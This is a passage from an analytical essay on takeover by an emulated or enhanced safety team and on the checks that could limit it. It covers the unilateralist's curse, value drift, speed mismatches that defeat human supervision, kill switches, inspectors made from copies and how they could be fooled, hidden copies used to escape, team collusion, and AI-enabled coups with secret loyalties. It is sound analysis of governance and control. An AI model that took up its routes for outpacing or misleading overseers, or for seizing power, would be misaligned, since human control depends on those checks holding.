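The altruist's argument also depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is without a takeover. Suppose a takeover has a 30 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, perhaps through a war or a badly chosen aim for a superintelligence. It would improve humanity's chances if the danger without it were 90 per cent, but greatly worsen them if the danger were 10 per cent. Well-informed people give estimates across that whole range. The team might be the best judge of the technical part of the question, but it would also gain power if the answer were 90 per cent.

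### The unilateralist's curse

The risk of a mistaken takeover grows if several groups could each attempt one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could alone do something that affects them all. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether the act would do more good than harm. The act happens if even one person thinks it is good, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

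Let *p* be the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful act to be good, and *N* the number of agents who can act alone. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If five teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 41 per cent. With fifty teams, it is 99.5 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish, reckless or biased towards action.

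Rabbits in Australia are a real example. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits, but for decades Australia had hardly any. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting and said that a few could do little harm. They multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

Bostrom and his co-authors advise each agent to consider why nobody else has acted. If four other teams could have carried out the plan and none did, they probably thought it was harmful, and they may be right. In one of the paper's examples, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever it expects any benefit, but if there are four agents, each should wait until the expected benefit is a standard deviation above zero. The agents could also pool their information or decide by majority vote. This advice assumes that the agents judge about equally well, so an enhanced team might think the advice didn't apply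 to it. The team could reasonably ignore ordinary people's doubts about a proof, but it would have much less reason to ignore their views on how they wanted to live.

The probabilities would be different for copies of one person, because they make the same errors. The table shows the chance that a harmful act goes ahead when five agents each have a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it.

| | Anyone can act alone | Majority vote |
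|---|---|---|
| Five independent people | 41% | 0.9% |
| Five copies that always agree | 10% | 10% |

If anyone can act alone, copies of one person are safer than different people, since the four extra copies add no new ways to be wrong. If the group votes, the copies are about twelve times as likely to make the mistake, because five identical votes contain no more information than one. Real copies would fall between the two rows, since they would have different experiences after the scan, and even one person can judge the same question differently on different days. A sponsor that wanted safety and good judgement would do better with different people and a rule against acting alone.

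Requiring unanimous agreement would go too far. If each of five independent people had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

The paper also warns that a vote among those who can perform an act leaves out many of its opponents, because people who thought the act was a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to do it. This concern applies well to the team, since researchers who disliked the idea of a small group settling the future would probably have refused to join. The paper suggests that the vote might, on moral grounds, include everyone the act affects.

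History gives some support to people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and his co-authors admit that conformity might not have served humanity well in the past, a point that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they also argue that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too deferential, so a tendency to act alone may have helped to correct this.

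The replies are reasonable, but the historical examples are poor guides to a team with decisive power. Ellsberg could publish documents, but he couldn't make the government end the war. Courts, newspapers and voters decided what to do with his information. People can usually ignore a mistaken dissident with that sort of influence, but not a team that could overrule every government.

### Value drift and saved copies

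A team might take control with good intentions and then lose them through value drift, a gradual change in what a person or lineage cares about. Most people's priorities change between the ages of 20 and 60, and nobody knows how they would change over 833 years, which is about what an emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed would live through in a month. If an emulated team running at that speed took power for just ten years, its members would live through 100,000 years before they were due to give it up.

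Shulman suggests regular restarts, which would keep drift from building up because no copy would run for long. But he warns that competition could push lineages to alter themselves in ways that raised productivity at the risk of insanity or a change of values. He therefore thinks it might be best to carefully select, test and cultivate the first emulations for benevolence before competition sets in.

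Resetting an emulation would preserve the first copy's mistakes along with its virtues. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", became a devout Christian in 1748 and then spent several years as captain of slave ships. He did not publicly condemn the slave trade until 1788. If a project had saved a copy of him in 1750 for his sincerity and reset it every morning, the copy would never have come to oppose the trade, and it would probably have regarded the older Newton's views as value drift.

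A project could try to tell moral learning from drift by keeping an early copy as a judge and asking it to approve any change in the team's aims. But the judge would have missed the reasoning behind the change. It might need years to catch up, and by then it could have drifted too. If it refused to catch up, it would understand the team's proposals about as well as an ordinary official.

Biologically enhanced researchers would change over a normal lifetime and could not be reset. They would also grow old and need successors.

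### Rulers who never die

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession has kept the worst governments from lasting. In Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death. While freer countries exist, totalitarian states must also either let future leaders learn from the outside world, which weakens those leaders' faith in the system, or fall behind it. Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and political movement towards world government.

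In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan describes Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, as a "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunist". Gorbachev didn't realise how dangerous his reforms were to the regime until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for that. Caplan thinks cautious careerists of this kind tend to replace a regime's true believers within a couple of generations.

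The evidence that a dictator's death brings change is mixed. *When Dictators Die* (2016) counts 11 of the world's 55 dictators as 69 or older, but considers their deaths unlikely to bring democracy because the systems they built will probably survive them. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice, and the regime has not softened much. The Soviet system also outlived Stalin by almost forty years, but it was much less murderous without him. A leader's death may therefore change how a regime treats people even when the regime survives.

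Emulation would remove even that chance, because the ruler would not age, and if an accident destroyed one copy, another with the same beliefs could take over. A participant in *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* argues that ruling families tend to lose power within a few generations, because genes are reshuffled and the children of exceptional people are usually less exceptional. This wouldn't apply to saved copies. If the copies ruled the whole world, they would also escape Caplan's dilemma, because there would be no freer country for anyone to visit.

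Caplan does not treat this as an urgent danger. On Econlib (2008), he wrote that anyone his work had made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. However, he was not considering a project to emulate people and give them a task on which everyone's survival might depend.

His examples are also tyrants, who wanted to stay in power. A well-meaning team might want to give it up and still find reasons to wait, since the governments it had overruled might put its members on trial or reopen the laboratories it had closed. In the Roman Republic, a dictator appointed for an emergency normally served for no more than six months, and this worked for centuries partly because wars and riots came to an end. The danger from AI would last for as long as people had computers and knew how to train a superintelligence. If the team promised to step down once the world was safe, the team itself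 would decide when that was.

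## What outside checks could do

If nobody can rely on the team's motives, outsiders need some way to limit what it does, but they would have to act at human speed. If a committee meets for an hour to discuss an emulated team running at 10,000 times normal speed, the team lives through 10,000 hours, or about 417 days, during the meeting. If the committee then takes a day to write a letter, the team has about another 27 years to work.

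### Supervising a faster mind

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a milder mismatch, which they expect AI to cause. They imagine the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would last 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if technology sped up tenfold and people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. With a 10,000-fold speedup, it would be as if they were awake for six seconds a day.

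Supervisors could not even read the team's work. Suppose each of the fifty researchers writes one page for every day they experience, and a supervisor can read 200 pages a day, which is optimistic for difficult mathematics. The table shows how many readers would be needed and how many years of thinking each researcher would get from a four-year lead.

| Speed-up factor | Length of a one-hour meeting for the team | Pages written per calendar day | Full-time readers needed | Value of a four-year lead |
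|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 50 | 1 | 4 years |
| 8 | 8 hours | 400 | 2 | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 days | 5,000 | 25 | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 42 days | 50,000 | 250 | 4,000 years |
| 10,000 | 417 days | 500,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 years |

A cap on the speed-up factor would therefore make oversight easier but sacrifice the team's lead. At a factor of eight, two people could read everything, and each hour a committee took to decide would be only a working day for the team. One per cent of today's AI chips would allow about that speed, so a hardware shortage might keep the first team slow enough to supervise even without a cap. But ordinary researchers with good AI may already work that fast, so a capped team would have little or no lead unless AI development had stopped.

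Pausing the team does not avoid this trade-off. If the supervisors ran it at 10,000 times normal speed for one minute a week and spent the rest of the week reading, the researchers would live through about seven days in that minute, so over a year they would think no faster than anyone else. The supervisors could instead read only the finished results. This might work for proofs, because a computer can check a proof much faster than people can find one. But the check would not show whether the team had proved the right theorem, or what else the researchers had discussed along the way.

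Biologically enhanced researchers would experience a one-hour meeting as one hour. Their supervisors could keep up with the pages but might not understand them.

### Owners who can switch the team off

Outsiders could own the computers and keep them switched off by default, so that the team would run only while the owners kept renewing its permit. Each permit would have to be very short, since a one-day permit would give the fastest team 27 years of subjective time.

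The owners could also limit the team's total amount of thinking by limiting its chips. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, from AI Impacts, explains that an emulation needs about the same amount of memory at any speed, so limiting memory would not slow it down. A limit on chips would still let the team speed up some members by running fewer of them. Hardware that runs fifty people at eight times human speed could in principle run one of them at 400 times. The owners would have to control the software too, because if the team found a way to run emulations with a tenth of the computing power, the same chips would run everyone ten times faster.

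Pausing an emulation would harm her much less than prison harms a human suspect, because she would notice nothing until she resumed. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) compares a person's survival as an emulation to waking from a coma. The owners could therefore pause the team on weak evidence, as long as losing a few weeks would not decide a race.

But they would need some evidence, and the whole team would have to be on their machines. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including private computers. That would require a great deal of surveillance to guard against only fifty people. States could also resort to force. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could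 kill them all. A team in one data centre would be just as exposed, unless it had hidden copies elsewhere.

Whoever controls the switch that shuts down the researchers might be more dangerous than the researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A government that could delete the researchers could also threaten to delete them unless they worked for it. Several rival governments could share the switch, but if each could stop the team alone, one might do so over a trade dispute.

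### Several teams

Other emulated teams could keep up with the first one and check its alignment method before anyone used it. They would be less likely to share its blind spots if they came from different people and countries.

Each extra team would need computing power, however. Hardware that could run one team of fifty at eight times human speed could run five such teams at only 1.6 times. The teams might also collude. After a few centuries of their own time, their members could have more in common with one another than with the slower officials who had appointed them.

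Hanson would rely on law. *Superintelligence 22*, a session of Grace's reading group, quotes his argument that people choosing a country to retire to care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether the inhabitants respect property. He thinks humans could prosper among far more capable minds if those minds kept peace with humans through the same law they used among themselves. Several teams would need such a law because each would have reason to fear the others. But the powerful can agree on a law that leaves out the weak. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming land in Africa without any Africans taking part.

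Adding more teams would make the world safer if the honest ones could stop a dishonest one, since a coup would then need the support of most teams. But if one team could act before the others responded, each additional team would raise the risk of disaster, as in the unilateralist's curse.

### Inspectors made from copies

Shulman designed a check that also works at the speed of emulations. He considers two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different lineage, which want to ban a dangerous technology. Neither will let the other's spies in, so they send joint inspection groups containing copies from both lineages:

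- The inspectors run inside a program that protects them from tampering. Its code is public, so both states can check it.
- Both lineages see what the group sees, and each member has an independent way to warn the outside world of a violation.
- All messages are public, and too short to hide a code.
- The program regularly returns the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they cannot carry home secrets that would help their own side attack.

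Bostrom and Shulman later suggested a simpler version, in which a digital inspector has full access to a private computer, reports whether a crime is happening, and then discards its memories of the inspection.

Governments that distrust the safety team could have officials they trust scanned and run alongside the researchers. Each emulated inspector would then have 417 days to study the work for every hour that passes for a human committee. This check addresses the speed mismatch more directly than any of the others. The sponsor would have to scan the inspectors before switching on the researchers, and running one inspector per researcher on the same chips would halve the team's speed.

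The resets are the weakest part of the design. An inspector who forgets everything each evening can't follow a theory that has taken the team a century to develop. The researchers would remember every inspection, so they could try one explanation after another until they found one that satisfied her. If the inspectors kept their memories, they would understand more, but they could leak secrets or grow fond of the researchers after living among them for centuries.

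A very short message also leaves out most of the evidence. If an inspector sent an alarm and the researchers called it a mistake, officials would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the details. The sensible rule would be to pause the team and investigate. Public code doesn't prove that a particular machine is running it either, because whoever supplied the chips might have altered them.

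Inspectors operating on the scale of the singleton that Shulman describes could access every computer in the world. They would be close to a world government if they were backed by a power that punished violations.

### Wide access to enhancement

Nobody can reset an enhanced human's memory, so the nearest equivalent check on a biologically enhanced team would be many enhanced people outside the team. The blogger Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (Tsvibt) wants wide access to enhancement so that no minority can use it to escape society's control. He argues that strong moral majorities usually regulate people who deviate from them, and that an enhanced majority would do this better.

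*HIA and X-risk part 2* adds that restricting intelligence enhancement to morally good people seems largely infeasible and ethically very fraught. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so society has a strong interest in equal access. The paper says an inventor need not share a method with everyone immediately. But it warns that if one regime enhanced its own people and didn't share the method, others might pursue advanced AI more urgently to avoid being overtaken, which would be an especially bad result for a safety project.

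The same essay collects objections to his view, not all of which he believes. Enhancement might speed up AI research more than its regulation, because research depends on difficult ideas, whereas regulation also depends on patient explanation and on officials having time to absorb it. Most people already alive would get little enhancement. Past some threshold, researchers might stay ahead of regulators, as tax evaders sometimes do. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also suggests that a large early group of enhanced people could form a cohesive community, and that society might be bad at regulating people so different from those it is used to.

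These objections are mostly about timing. If wealthy families in a few countries got access first, most people could remain unenhanced for a generation, which is long enough for an early group to take control. In the long run, wide access looks like a good check on a biologically enhanced team, because the team couldn't make fast-running copies of its members and would face many equally capable people.

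This check would do little about an emulated team at present. Even if all the world's AI chips did nothing else, they could run spiking models of only about 40,000 people at human speed, or roughly one in 200,000 of the world's population.

Wide access also helps attackers. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* expects the strong hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to spread to competitors' models and eventually to open ones. A smaller group could then disrupt a country's digital infrastructure at an opportune moment. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends building defences that make it safe to spread powerful technology, because locking it down would concentrate power. This seems right where defence can keep up. A government can sensibly share methods for securing software, but publishing a design for an unaligned superintelligence would be reckless.

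### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

Coups have usually needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. 80,000 Hours similarly points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, but a small group with a large AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone that its plans were acceptable.

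Copies of emulated people could replace a human workforce in the same way. But an emulated researcher has aims of her own, so she might refuse an order that an obedient AI would carry out, such as an order to help her sponsor stage a coup. She might also attempt a coup herself. Making the team more obedient reduces the risk that the researchers seize power but increases the risk that their sponsor does.

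Some of the safeguards 80,000 Hours lists would apply here almost unchanged. Governments could require transparency about what the team can do, spread data centres across several democracies, and write contracts that give no single party too much influence. Strong information security would matter even more, since a thief could take the researchers themselves. Bostrom and Shulman say piracy of a digital mind can amount to kidnapping.

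Whistleblower protection works better for people than for machines. Any team member could report a plot if she had a way to contact outsiders that neither her colleagues nor the sponsor controlled. An emulated member would also need protection against the operator replacing her with a copy saved before she learned of the plot. An outside body could keep its own regular backups of each emulated member and wake one if it suspected this had happened.

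Sharing access needs more care. 80,000 Hours suggests giving legislators and auditors the best AI capabilities when general release would be unsafe. A legislature could have the right to ask the emulated team questions, but it could not simply copy a researcher and set her to work.

Training an AI to follow the law is one of the most promising safeguards against coups, but it is the one that transfers least well to emulated people. A developer can adjust a model until it refuses to help with a power grab. Doing the same to an emulated person would be brainwashing, and it might damage the judgement that made her useful. A participant in *Superintelligence 22* feared that even small changes could have unexpected effects, because brains evolved to survive injury and ageing, not edits to their software. A sponsor could still choose people who respect the law, agree terms with them and enforce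 those terms.

Auditors could look for secret loyalties by testing copies in staged situations, as Shulman proposes, but they would be deceiving people, perhaps thousands of times. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively hold that an accurate emulation would be conscious and that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent. They also doubt that consent is always enough, since an unusually compliant person could copy herself into an enormous exploited underclass. A researcher who agreed before her scan to be tested and paused might withdraw her consent after living that way for a century.

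They suggest that society may owe early AIs compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and could save copies of them and compensate those copies once the danger has passed. The same arrangement would suit an emulated team. It would also make the checks safer, because researchers who expected freedom and a good life afterwards would have less reason to escape.

Enhanced humans would have ordinary legal rights from the beginning. A government could restrict their access to computers and require them to disclose their work, but it could not lawfully switch them off.

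### Whether dividing power restarts the race

All these checks divide power, but the team is supposed to end a race among people who already hold power separately. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a sole AI developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. Two emulated teams in rival countries would have that pressure, and each could gain by running faster or loosening its inspectors' control slightly. The pressure would be worst if both believed that the leader could make its lead permanent and use it to shut down every other programme, as does one school of thought that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes.

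This is a strong argument against creating rival teams but a weaker one for leaving a single team unchecked. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a takeover would end the race within one country, but not necessarily the race between countries. Other governments that saw a single team pulling ahead would have strong reason to start their own or attack it. 80,000 Hours likewise thinks that concentrating power could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful people more willing to gamble. It adds that even warning about power grabs can start a scramble for power if everyone concludes that everyone else is planning to seize it.

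Governments could avoid some of this by keeping one team and sharing control over it. With only one team, the researchers would have no rival to beat. Several governments would hold the switch, send inspectors and receive the results, so no single government could command the researchers. The work would go slowly, since the governments would have to agree on what the team could do next. During a worldwide halt, they could take years over it. If AI development continued, a government that lost patience could copy the researchers and run the copies faster on its own chips.
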